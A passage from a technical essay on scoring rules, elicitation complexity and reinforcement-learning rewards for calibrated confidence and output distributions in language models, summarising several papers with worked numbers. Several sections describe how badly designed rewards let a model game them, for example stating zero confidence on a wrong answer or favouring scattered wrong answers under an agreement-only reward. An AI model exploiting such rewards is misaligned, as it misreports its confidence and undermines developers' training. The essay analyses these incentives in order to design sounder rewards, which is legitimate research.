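The relative weights of the losses matter only if the model can't get every number right. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (Hu and Kash, 2025) studies models that are too simple to do so. Suppose the model has to describe delivery times with a Poisson distribution, whose variance always equals its mean. With all the weight on the loss for m, the fitted distribution has a variance of 2.6. With all the weight on the loss for s, the variance is about 3.2, which is closer to 6.64 but still far from it. In most of Hu and Kash's simulations, the estimate moved steadily in one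 direction as a weight increased, and it was often best to give one of the losses no weight.

*Expected shortfall*, a common measure of financial risk, is the average over a given worst fraction of outcomes. If half of the slowest 20% of deliveries take 10 days and the other half take 3, the expected shortfall for that 20% is 6.5 days. Expected shortfall is not elicitable alone, but Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, prove that it is elicitable together with the quantile at which the worst fraction begins, here 3 days, as long as that quantile is unique. Earlier examples of properties that are elicitable together, such as the mean and variance, could all be converted into numbers that are elicitable separately. Fissler and Ziegel's result refuted a conjecture that this is always possible.

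Their score relies on a cost whose lowest average is the expected shortfall. For a reported quantile x, let

C = x + 5 × max(y − x, 0),

where 5 is 1/0.2. The average of C is lowest at x = 3, where it is 3 + 5 × 0.1 × 7 = 6.5. The model reports x together with z, its prediction of the average cost.

The obvious loss, (z − C)², doesn't work because the model can report x = 10, which makes C exactly 10 every time, and then predict z = 10 with no error. Similarly, a language model given only the Brier reward can answer "banana" with 0% confidence. Both losses depend on how well the model predicts the result, regardless of whether the result is good.

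One of Fissler and Ziegel's scores, rewritten for delays instead of profits, is the loss

e^(−z/10) × (C − z − 10).

The factor in front is always positive, so the model does best by minimizing the average of C, whatever z is. The best z is then that minimum average. The honest report of 3 and 6.5 has an expected loss of −5.2, which is lower than the −3.7 from reporting 10 and 10.

RLCR's reward, correctness minus the Brier loss, has the same structure. For grade a and confidence q, it equals q² + 2q(a − q), where the factor 2q is never negative. As explained earlier, giving the most likely answer with its true probability maximizes the expected reward, so RLCR elicits both the answer and its probability.

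### How many numbers does a property need?

The *elicitation complexity* of a property is the smallest number of reports from which one can calculate it, where a single score on one outcome must elicit all the reports together. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2018) proves that the variance has a complexity of 2. A property can violate the mixture condition and still have a complexity of 1. The square of the mean violates it, because it is 1 for a quantity that is always 1 and for a quantity that is always −1, but 0 for their even mixture. Its complexity is still 1 because the model can report the mean and the user can square it.

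The definition needs a restriction because a single real number could, in principle, encode a whole distribution in its digits. Frongillo and Kash therefore focus on *identifiable* reports. A report is identifiable if some formula in the report and the outcome averages to zero exactly when the report is correct. For the mean, that formula is r − y, where r is the report and y is the outcome.

With this restriction, some properties have infinite complexity. One is the mode of a continuous distribution, the point where the probability density is highest. The correctness reward can't elicit it, because every exact value has probability zero, so every report gets zero reward. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) prove in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* that no finite number of identifiable reports determines the mode, even if the distributions are limited to mixtures of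 bell curves.

The proof uses a density with many separate bumps of nearly equal height. Fixing k reports puts k linear conditions on the heights. If there are more than k bumps, one can adjust the heights to make a different bump the tallest without changing the reports.

A grader that accepts numerical answers within a tolerance ε only partly solves the problem. It elicits the center of the interval of width 2ε that contains the most probability, and this center approaches the mode as ε shrinks. But this center is hard to find from data. Dearborn and Frongillo describe Heinrich's simulations, which tested six tolerances on a distribution with two peaks. At every tolerance, the estimate was closer to the higher peak in at most 438 of 1,000 trials.

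Brehmer and Strokorb prove that, under mild conditions, many properties of a distribution's extreme tail also have infinite complexity. A simple example is the largest possible outcome. Suppose one courier never takes more than 3 days and another takes up to 10. If the slower courier has a one-in-a-million chance of getting the parcel, the largest possible delivery time is 10 days. But that chance barely changes the expected loss of any report. Since "3" must score better than "10" when the faster courier is certain to get the parcel, it still scores better when the slower courier might get it, if the chance is small enough.

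Reporting the whole distribution doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the parcel also has a one-in-a-million chance of taking 1,000 days. Leaving this out raises the model's average loss under the CRPS by only about a billionth of a day. Brehmer and Strokorb show that under every proper score, forecasts with badly wrong tails can score almost as well as the truth.

### Observing more than one outcome

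Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, keep the report short and give the score more data. The model makes one report about a distribution, and the score uses several independent draws from it. (Calibration error over a batch also uses many outcomes, but those belong to different answers, each with its own confidence.)

With two draws, the average of ½(y₁ − y₂)² is the variance. Expanding the square gives the mean of y² minus the product of the two means, and the draws have the same mean. Squared error elicits the average of any quantity that the training program can observe, so the loss

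(r − ½(y₁ − y₂)²)²

elicits the variance with a single report. Two draws from a constant never differ, which gives 0. Two flips of the fair coin differ half of the time, which gives ½ × ½ = ¼.

The mixture condition now applies to distributions of pairs. If someone picks one of the two constants at random and draws from it twice, the result is 0 and 0 or 1 and 1. Two flips of a fair coin can also produce 0 and 1, so the coin's pairs are not a mixture of the constants' pairs. This requires the draws to be independent. If the two parcels travel in the same van, their delivery times will be too similar, and the best report will be lower than the true variance.

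A second draw reduces the number of reports needed much more when the property is the chance that two draws agree, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. For the parcel, this is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. The loss (r − 1{y₁ = y₂})² elicits it, where r is the report and 1{y₁ = y₂} is 1 if the draws agree and 0 otherwise. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues show that with only one draw, this property needs as many reports as the whole distribution. With 1,000 possible outcomes, a second draw therefore reduces the number of reports from 999 to one.

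The training program can also reward a judgment about whether the variance is above some limit v if it has two draws, but not if it has only one outcome. For example, it could give a reward of ½(y₁ − y₂)² − v for the answer "above" and 0 for "below". The average reward for "above" is positive exactly when the variance exceeds v.

But no loss on two draws directly elicits the fourth central moment, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues show this with biased coins. The moment is 0.07 for coins whose two flips differ 20% or 46.7% of the time, but 0.08 for coins whose flips differ 26.7% or 40% of the time.

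Two draws are not enough to reward an accurate report of the fourth central moment. Suppose someone picks a coin at random from those whose fourth central moment is 0.07, favoring heads as often as tails, and flips it twice. The odds of picking a more or less biased coin can be set so that the flips differ 30% of the time. The same is possible with coins whose fourth central moment is 0.08. The loss would have to favor a report of 0.07 in the first case and 0.08 in the second, which is impossible because the pairs of flips have the same distribution. Four draws are enough, because the fourth central moment can be written as an average of products of up to four draws. For the largest possible outcome, no fixed number of draws is enough, because an outcome with a small enough probability barely changes the expected loss.

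Repeated draws are easy to get when several people label the same item or a simulation can run again, but many questions have only one outcome. For these, *Multi-Observation Regression* (Frongillo, Mehta and colleagues, 2018) combines outcomes from similar inputs. For example, a bank can't repeat a day's trading, but it might use the losses from neighboring days.

This works if the distribution changes slowly from one input to the next and only a few features describe each input. One of their guarantees requires a number of data points that grows with (√d/ε)ᵈ, where d is the number of features and ε is the distance allowed between inputs. With ε = 0.1, this factor is 10 for one feature and 10¹⁵ for ten. They also prove that such poor scaling is unavoidable. Since a few features rarely capture a question in ordinary language, a language model would probably need real repeated draws.

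The table lists what makes each property elicitable. A dash means that none of these works settles the case.

| Property | One report, one outcome | Extra reports | Extra outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes, squared error | not needed | not needed |
| Quantile | yes, pinball loss, if unique | not needed | not needed |
| Ratio of averages | yes, weighted squared error | not needed | not needed |
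| Most likely of a finite set of answers | yes, correctness reward, allowing ties | not needed | not needed |
| Variance | no | the mean | one more draw |
| Expected shortfall | no | the matching quantile | — |
| Chance that two draws agree, n possible outcomes | no, if n is above 2 | n − 1 probabilities in all | one more draw |
| Mode of a continuous distribution | no | no finite number of identifiable reports | — |
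| Largest possible outcome | no | no finite number, under mild conditions | no fixed number |

### How sure is the model of its own probability?

A model can report a 50% chance of heads for a coin known to be fair, or for a biased coin that is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of heads. A few test flips would improve the forecast for the biased coin but not for the fair one, so a user deciding whether to gather more evidence would want to know which case applies. To tell the user, the model would have to report a distribution over the probability of heads, which describes its *second-order uncertainty*.

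No score on a single flip can reward an honest report of this kind. Heads comes up 50% of the time in both situations, so any report has the same expected score in both, and the same report is best in both. This holds however many numbers the report contains. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) study scores that compare a reported distribution over probabilities with one outcome. They conclude that none of these scores encourages honesty about second-order uncertainty the way a strictly proper score does for ordinary probabilities.

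Some scores even reward the model for hiding its uncertainty. Suppose the model reports a distribution over a coin's probability of heads, and its loss is the Brier loss averaged over that distribution. Whichever side comes up, reporting "10% or 90%, equally likely" has a loss of 0.41, while reporting "certainly 50%" has a loss of 0.25. The model gets a lower loss by claiming to know that the coin is fair, even when it knows that the coin is biased.

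Two flips of the same coin do distinguish the two situations. A fair coin gives the same result twice 50% of the time, while the biased coin repeats its result 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Equivalently, after seeing one head, an honest model still gives the fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads on the second flip but raises its forecast for the biased coin to 82%. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues mention an earlier proposal that uses two flips in this way to elicit a person's confidence in an estimate of a coin's bias.

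Johnson and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to machine learning in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They train a model on pairs of answers to the same question and let it "cheat" by using one answer to predict the other. Cheating helps a calibrated model only if it lacks information about the question.

A user can infer how uncertain the model is from the size of the benefit. For the biased coin, an honest model gives two heads a probability of 0.41. If the flips were independent given the model's information, this would be 0.5² = 0.25. The difference, 0.16, is the variance of the coin's unknown probability of heads, so the standard deviation is 0.4. An ordinary proper score on the pair rewards the model for stating these probabilities honestly.

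Johnson and colleagues prove that ordinary calibration over pairs is equivalent to *second-order calibration*, which roughly means that the model's implied variance matches how far its probabilities are from the true ones. They use a model that is calibrated over pairs to construct confidence intervals for an answer's true probability and a test for answers whose true probability is zero. For yes-or-no questions, they can construct useful intervals even from a miscalibrated model if they have a separate set of paired answers.

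Pairs of flips reveal only the mean and variance of the model's uncertainty. Suppose the unknown probability of heads is 0, 0.5 or 1, with chances of 32%, 36% and 32%. The mean is again 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, so pairs of flips have the same distribution as with the biased coin. It takes four flips to tell the two beliefs apart.

Pairs also add nothing when the question is whether one particular answer is correct. A reliable grader gives the same answer the same grade every time, so the unknown long-run frequency is either 0 or 1. Stating a probability p that the answer is correct therefore already implies that the variance of this frequency is p(1 − p). Separate attempts at the same question can get different grades, but the model itself produces the distribution of attempts, and training changes it.

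## Can a per-sample reward shape the spread of a model's own answers?

Developers sometimes want a model's answers to the same question to have a particular distribution. A model that simulates survey respondents should say "yes" about as often as people do, and a model that suggests company names shouldn't suggest the same one every time. A fixed per-sample reward can't train for either, because a model that always gives the highest-reward answer does at least as well as one that varies its answers.

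Suppose a developer asks the model for coin flips and wants heads half the time. Let H be the average reward for writing "heads", T the average reward for writing "tails", and s the probability that the model writes "heads". The expected reward is

sH + (1 − s)T = T + s(H − T),

which is a straight line in s. If H is larger than T, the model does best by always writing "heads", and if T is larger, by always writing "tails". If the two are equal, every value of s earns the same. Half heads can therefore be one optimum among many, but never the only one. With H = T, all the advantages in GRPO are zero, so nothing corrects a model that drifts toward heads.

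The same argument holds for any number of outputs. If π(y) is the probability of output y and R(y) is its average reward, the expected reward is Σ π(y)R(y). This is a weighted average of the R(y) values, so it can't exceed the largest one. The model reaches that maximum by always writing the output that has the largest R(y).

A per-sample reward can train a model to state its confidence honestly, because the honest report is a single output. A model that should say "70%" can say it every time. But if the right answer to a question is "Paris" with probability 0.7 and "Lyon" with probability 0.3, the model earns the highest correctness reward on average by always answering "Paris". In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 answers to each medical question from a model trained on single-answer correctness and got an average of only about four different diagnoses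 per question.

### Goals that are averages and goals that are not

A per-sample reward can represent any goal that is an average over outputs, such as accuracy, cost, length or the share of answers that contain an insult. Entropy, the variance of results, equal treatment of two groups and closeness to a target distribution are not averages of this kind.

Equal treatment gives a simple proof. Suppose a model approves or rejects loan applications from two groups, and the developer cares only that the approval rates are equal. Approving everyone and rejecting everyone should then both be optimal. Since each decision earns its own reward, the total for these two policies equals the total for approving only the first group and approving only the second. If the first two are optimal, the other two must be as well, although they are as unequal as possible. (The proof about calibration used the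 same exchange.)

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study rewards that score each step using only the current state and action. They give an example with the same structure, in which an agent has two possible actions in each of two states. Three of the four combinations are acceptable, but any Markov reward that makes those three optimal makes the fourth optimal too. They define a task as a set of acceptable behaviors, a ranking of behaviors or a ranking of the sequences of events that result. For each kind, they prove that some tasks have no Markov reward, and they give efficient algorithms that find a reward when one exists. They consider only deterministic behavior, so the difficulty also arises for goals that don't require randomness.

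Combining several goals has a similar limit. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single Markov reward can rank policies by several objectives only if the ranking is equivalent to one given by a weighted sum of them. Suppose one answer satisfies only the first of two groups of users and another satisfies only the second. A developer who wants to maximize the satisfaction of the worse-off group should have the model give each answer half the time. But under any weighted sum, always giving one of the two answers is at least as good as mixing them.

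Skalse and Abate note that for any deterministic policy, there is a reward that makes it optimal. They still ask that a reward rank all policies correctly, because training in complex environments rarely finds the best one. The best policy for a developer who wants low variance may be deterministic, but the developer would need to know that policy already to write a per-sample reward for it.

One limit they identify matters less for language models. They show that Markov rewards can't express the sort of risk aversion that prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0. A reward computed at the end of a rollout can, because it can depend on the total. If the reward is the square root of the result, the certain 5 earns 2.24 and the gamble earns 1.66 on average. A per-sample reward can therefore express a dislike of large losses, but not the goal of minimizing variance.

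### Rewards that change with the model's probabilities

The linearity argument depends on R(y) staying the same as the model changes. A training program can instead recalculate the reward from the model's current probabilities.

The best-known example rewards *entropy*, which is the average of −ln π(y), where π(y) is the model's probability of writing y. Entropy is highest when all outputs are equally likely. Each sampled output gets a reward of −ln π(y). If the model writes "heads" 90% of the time, "heads" gets 0.11 and "tails" gets 2.30, so training makes "tails" more likely. At 50% the rewards are equal, and if "tails" becomes more likely than "heads", training makes "heads" more likely again. If training kept using the rewards from the 90% model, the best policy would be to write "tails" every time.

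The same method can match the model's output distribution π to a target distribution t. The reward ln t(y) − ln π(y) is positive for outputs the model writes too rarely and negative for those it writes too often. Its average over the model's outputs is zero if the distributions match and negative otherwise. Many training runs already include such a term, with the original model's probabilities as the target, to keep the model from changing too much.

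A version based on the Brier score comes from *decision models*, which choose among listed options and give each a probability. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, describe an open-source project that samples an option a and rewards it with c − p, where c is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that the model gave it. A basic policy-gradient method changes the log probability of the sampled option in proportion to its reward. With the reward held fixed during this step, the average update is

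Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ)∇ln pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ
= −½ ∇ Σ (pₐ − cₐ)²,

because p∇ln p = ∇p. The last expression is half the step that would directly reduce the Brier loss over all the options. Although each reward concerns one sampled option, the model learns to choose every option as often as it is right.

If the model answers "Paris" 90% of the time in the earlier "Paris" and "Lyon" question, the average reward is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 for "Paris" and 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2 for "Lyon". Training therefore moves the model back toward answering "Paris" 70% of the time, where both average rewards are zero.

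The average reward is a misleading measure of progress here. It is zero at the correct 70/30 split but 0.02 at 60/40, where "Paris" earns +0.1 and "Lyon" −0.1. A developer who kept the model version with the highest average reward would therefore keep one whose answers are too evenly spread.

Antunes and colleagues don't use this reward. Their training data include the right option, so they can apply proper scoring rules directly to all the probabilities, without the noise from sampling. They consider reinforcement learning the right tool when only the chosen option gets a grade. For example, an office that sends a document to one department may learn that the choice was wrong without learning which department was right.

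These rewards all require the probability of the answer. A decision model computes it for every option, but a reasoning model can reach the same answer through many different texts, and the program has only the probability of the text it sampled. Rewarding −ln π for that text could teach the model to reword its reasoning while always giving the same answer. But the program can estimate an answer's probability by counting how often it appears in other rollouts.

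### Rewards that compare two rollouts

Let y₁ and y₂ be two independent answers to the same prompt, and let t be the target distribution. Consider the reward

2t(y₁) − 1{y₁ = y₂},

where the last term is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. The chance of a match is Σ π(y)², so the expected reward is

2 Σ π(y)t(y) − Σ π(y)²
= Σ t(y)² − Σ (π(y) − t(y))².

The first sum on the last line doesn't depend on the model, and the second is zero only when the model's distribution matches the target, so matching the target is the unique optimum.

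Suppose the target is 70% for one answer and 30% for the other. A model that matches this target gives two identical answers with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so its expected reward is 2 × 0.58 − 0.58 = 0.58. A model that always gives the first answer has an expected reward of 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.40, and one that gives it 90% or 50% of the time has an expected reward of 0.50.

The formula is a form of the Brier score that treats the model's own distribution as a forecast of an outcome drawn from t. The second rollout provides an estimate of Σ π(y)², which the program can't calculate. The developer doesn't need to know t if the program can draw one real answer from it, such as a randomly chosen person's reply to a survey question. The program can then replace t(y₁) with 1 if y₁ equals that reply and 0 otherwise, and the average reward stays the same.

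The two answers must come from separate rollouts. If the model wrote both in one output, it could coordinate them, and the reward would again be linear in the probabilities of its outputs. Suppose the pair is scored symmetrically, as t(y₁) + t(y₂) minus the penalty for a match. Writing the first answer twice would earn 0.4 and writing one of each would earn 1, so the model would do best by always writing one of each. Its answers would then be split evenly instead of 70/30.

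With m independent rollouts, the expected reward can be a polynomial of degree up to m in the model's probabilities. This determines which goals a reward can represent exactly:

| Goal | Independent rollouts needed |
|---|---|
| High average accuracy or low average cost | 1 |
| Low variance of results | 2 |
| Low chance that two answers match | 2 |
| Small squared distance from a target distribution | 2 |
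| Small squared difference between two groups' approval rates | 2 for each group |
| High entropy | no fixed number is enough |

To estimate the variance of results, the program takes half the squared difference between two results, as it did when the model reported a variance. For approval rates, it draws two pairs of decisions, with one decision from each group in each pair, and multiplies the two differences. Entropy is not a polynomial in the answer probabilities, so no reward based only on a fixed number of sampled answers has an average exactly equal to the entropy. A developer who wants varied answers can instead penalize matches between sampled answers.

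### From a group's score to credit for one rollout

*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) applies this idea to models that can describe a distribution but fail to sample from it. When asked to flip a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave "heads" a probability of 67.8%. For five of six common distribution families, it could nearly always name the right family and parameters, so it usually interpreted the request correctly.

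The obvious reward, which compares a whole group of rollouts with the target and gives every rollout the group's score, teaches the model nothing in GRPO because all the rewards in the group are identical. Arabi and colleagues also split 256 rollouts into four subgroups and compared the subgroups' scores. This gives some signal, but the trained model had the same median error as the untrained one. The subgroup objective is also biased, since even a perfect sampler's draws rarely match the target exactly, and for some targets the model gets a better expected score by never producing the rarest outcomes.

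Their solution gives each rollout its own reward,

2 × (target probability of its answer − share of the other rollouts with the same answer).

This reward is twice the decision model's reward, with the target replacing the grade and a frequency replacing the model's own probability. They prove that the average update, before GRPO subtracts the mean, is exactly the step that reduces the squared distance from the target.

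Suppose the target is 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, and six rollouts produce three A's, one B, one C and one invalid answer. For each A, two of the other five rollouts are also A, so it earns 2 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.2. B earns 0.6, C earns 0.4 and the invalid answer earns 0. After GRPO subtracts the mean of about 0.27, the advantages are +0.33 for B, +0.13 for C, −0.07 for each A and −0.27 for the invalid answer.

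The count should leave out the rollout itself, because an answer always matches itself and including that match would push the model toward fewer distinct answers. Subtracting the group mean creates a smaller push in the same direction. With only two rollouts, both have the same penalty for matching, so subtraction removes the penalty completely. The remaining reward is linear and is maximized by always giving the most likely answer. For the 70/30 target, the optimum after subtraction is to give the more likely answer 90% of the time with three rollouts, 73% with eight and just over 70% with the 64 that Arabi and colleagues used. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

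They measured error as the *total variation distance* (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities) minus the distance a perfect sampler would have with the same number of draws. Training took about an hour on one graphics processor.

| Test | Error before training | Error after training |
|---|---|---|
| Training distributions, without the Zipf family | 0.48 | 0.10 |
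| Same families, new parameters | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Five new families | 0.59 | 0.38 |

For the coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model's probability of answering "heads" fell to 4.1%, which is much better but still about eight times too high. On the new families, the best method without training removed only 19% of the error, even though the researchers used the right answer to tune its sampling temperature (how random its outputs are) separately for each target.

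Ordinary supervised training on the target probabilities was a stronger baseline, with a lower error on new parameters (0.09) and nearly the same error on new families (0.41). But it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 58% to 48%, and nearly halved its score on an instruction-following test. The reinforcement-learning reward left both scores almost unchanged.

The size of each reward matters as well as its sign. When Arabi and colleagues replaced the reward with +1 for answers that were too rare among the other rollouts and −1 for those that were too common, the model did almost as well on most families of distributions, but it failed on Zipf distributions, which have many rare outcomes. With 64 rollouts, an outcome with a target probability of 0.1% usually doesn't appear in the other 63, so it usually earns +1 until the model produces it about 1.1% of the time.

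In a separate experiment, the prompts stated either how people in different countries had answered opinion questions or the proportions of colored balls in an urn. Training removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts of these kinds, and 61% to 72% on a task that was not in the training data, about the book preferences of different demographic groups. This time the MMLU score fell by 2.1 points. All the trained models had 1.5 billion parameters and chose from a finite set of outcomes, so it's unclear how well the method would work for free-form text.

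### Rewarding agreement among right answers

Another reward that compares rollouts measures confidence by the spread of their answers. If a model gives the same answer in 15 of 16 rollouts, one might trust it more than if it gives 16 different answers. This measure fails when the model repeats a wrong answer. The correctness reward doesn't discourage such repetition, because it gives zero to every wrong answer whether or not the other rollouts agree with it.

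In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) add a second reward to the one for correctness. A right answer earns the share of the other rollouts that agree with it, and a wrong answer earns the share that disagree. Another language model judges whether two answers mean the same thing. After training, they sample 16 answers, group them by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups. The confidence is e^(−entropy), which is 1 if all the answers agree, 0.5 if they split evenly between two meanings and 1/16 if they all differ.

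Without the correctness reward, this fails in nearly the same way as the Brier reward alone. Suppose the model is right 20% of the time and its wrong answers all differ. A right answer agrees with 20% of the others and gets a reward of 0.2 on average, while a wrong answer gets 1. Training therefore makes wrong answers more likely. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 training examples.

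The weight on agreement matters for the same reason as the weight on the Brier loss. With a correctness reward of 1 and a weight λ on agreement, a right answer in the same situation earns 1 + λs, where s is the chance of being right, and a wrong answer earns λ. Right answers always earn more if λ is at most 1. Yu and colleagues raise λ from 0.8 to 1.2 during training, so by the end, scattered wrong answers earn more than right ones on questions that the model gets right less than 17% of the time. This may have contributed to their Llama model's lower accuracy on HotpotQA, which was 27%, compared with 31% for the correctness reward alone, though they didn't test this explanation.

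The agreement reward is 1 − |c − a|, where c is the share of rollouts that agree with an answer and a is the answer's grade. This is the absolute-error score, which favors extreme reports, so it isn't a proper score for confidence either. The formula doesn't guarantee that agreement will equal accuracy, so the evidence for the reward has to come from experiments. Yu and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, without giving them the source paragraphs, and tested them on HotpotQA and three other question sets. Each table cell shows average ECE, then average AUROC.

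| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 / 0.75 | 0.26 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.74 |
| Correctness only | 0.19 / 0.77 | 0.26 / 0.78 | 0.21 / 0.75 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.20 / 0.78 | 0.12 / 0.76 | 0.13 / 0.80 |
| RLCR | 0.16 / 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.70 | 0.18 / 0.68 |
| Correctness + agreement | 0.11 / 0.83 | 0.11 / 0.87 | 0.13 / 0.80 |

The first two rows and the last use the spread of 16 answers as the confidence, so they are directly comparable, and the agreement reward clearly helped. The improvement also held in nearly every comparison when the researchers calculated confidence from the same answers in four other ways. The comparison with RLCR and Rewarding Doubt is less direct because those methods estimated whether one answer was right from a single attempt, while the agreement method estimated whether at least half of 16 attempts were right.

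Using agreement as confidence is also awkward in practice because the 16 answers to each question need up to 120 pairwise comparisons. Counting shared words instead of using a language model to compare answers gave a similar ECE but a lower AUROC, especially for full-sentence answers, where paraphrases may have few words in common.

### Several answers in one output

A model can also express the spread in a single output by listing several answers with a probability for each. The expected reward is still linear in the probabilities of whole outputs, so always writing the same list is optimal, but that repetition no longer matters because the list itself describes a distribution. If a user needs random draws, an ordinary program can sample from the list.

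When an untrained model lists possible outcomes with probabilities, the list may be no better than its samples. Arabi and colleagues asked their small model for such lists, which were typically 0.71 away from the target in total variation distance. A scoring rule can correct these probabilities because it grades each listed answer separately.

Puri and colleagues extended RLCR in this way. Their model reasons once, then writes K different answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier loss of the K confidences, with an additional reward for following the format and not repeating answers. If answer i has probability pᵢ of being right and the model states that probability, the expected reward is

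Σ [pᵢ − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K].

For K = 1 this is p², as in RLCR. For K = 3, each answer contributes (2pᵢ + pᵢ²)/3, which rises with pᵢ, so the model does best by listing the three answers most likely to be right. The incentive is also stronger than in RLCR for unlikely answers, because the Brier loss has only a third of its usual weight. Raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.07 to the reward instead of 0.01.

They trained Qwen3-8B on three kinds of problem. DDXPlus describes patients whose symptoms fit several diagnoses, and MBPP contains short programming tasks with many correct solutions. HotpotQA was used with one or both of the necessary paragraphs removed, so each question had one right answer but the model often couldn't find it. Each table cell gives the result for single-answer RLCR, sampled three times to form a set, followed by the result for the version that lists three answers.

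| Problems | Right answers per set | First answer right | ECE of the first answer | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.65 / 0.77 | 55% / 43% | 0.02 / 0.01 | 1,378 / 510 |
| HotpotQA, paragraphs missing | 0.22 / 0.27 | 17% / 19% | 0.13 / 0.31 | 1,782 / 622 |
| MBPP | 0.89 / 1.38 | 27% / 48% | 0.53 / 0.37 | 518 / 251 |

The lists contained more right answers and needed at most half as many tokens, since the model reasoned only once. On DDXPlus, however, the first answer was right much less often. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so it gives the model no direct incentive to put the best one first. A user who wants a single diagnosis would do better with the single-answer model.

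The large improvement on MBPP is hard to interpret because the single-answer baseline was weak. When asked for three programs, the untrained model got the first one right 37% of the time, compared with 27% for the model trained to write one.

On HotpotQA, listing three answers made calibration worse. The model strongly tended to give confidences that added up to 1, which implies that the right answer is certain to be on the list. The list contained it only 27% of the time. The Brier loss penalizes this overconfidence, but Puri and colleagues found that the model didn't explore enough during training to correct it.
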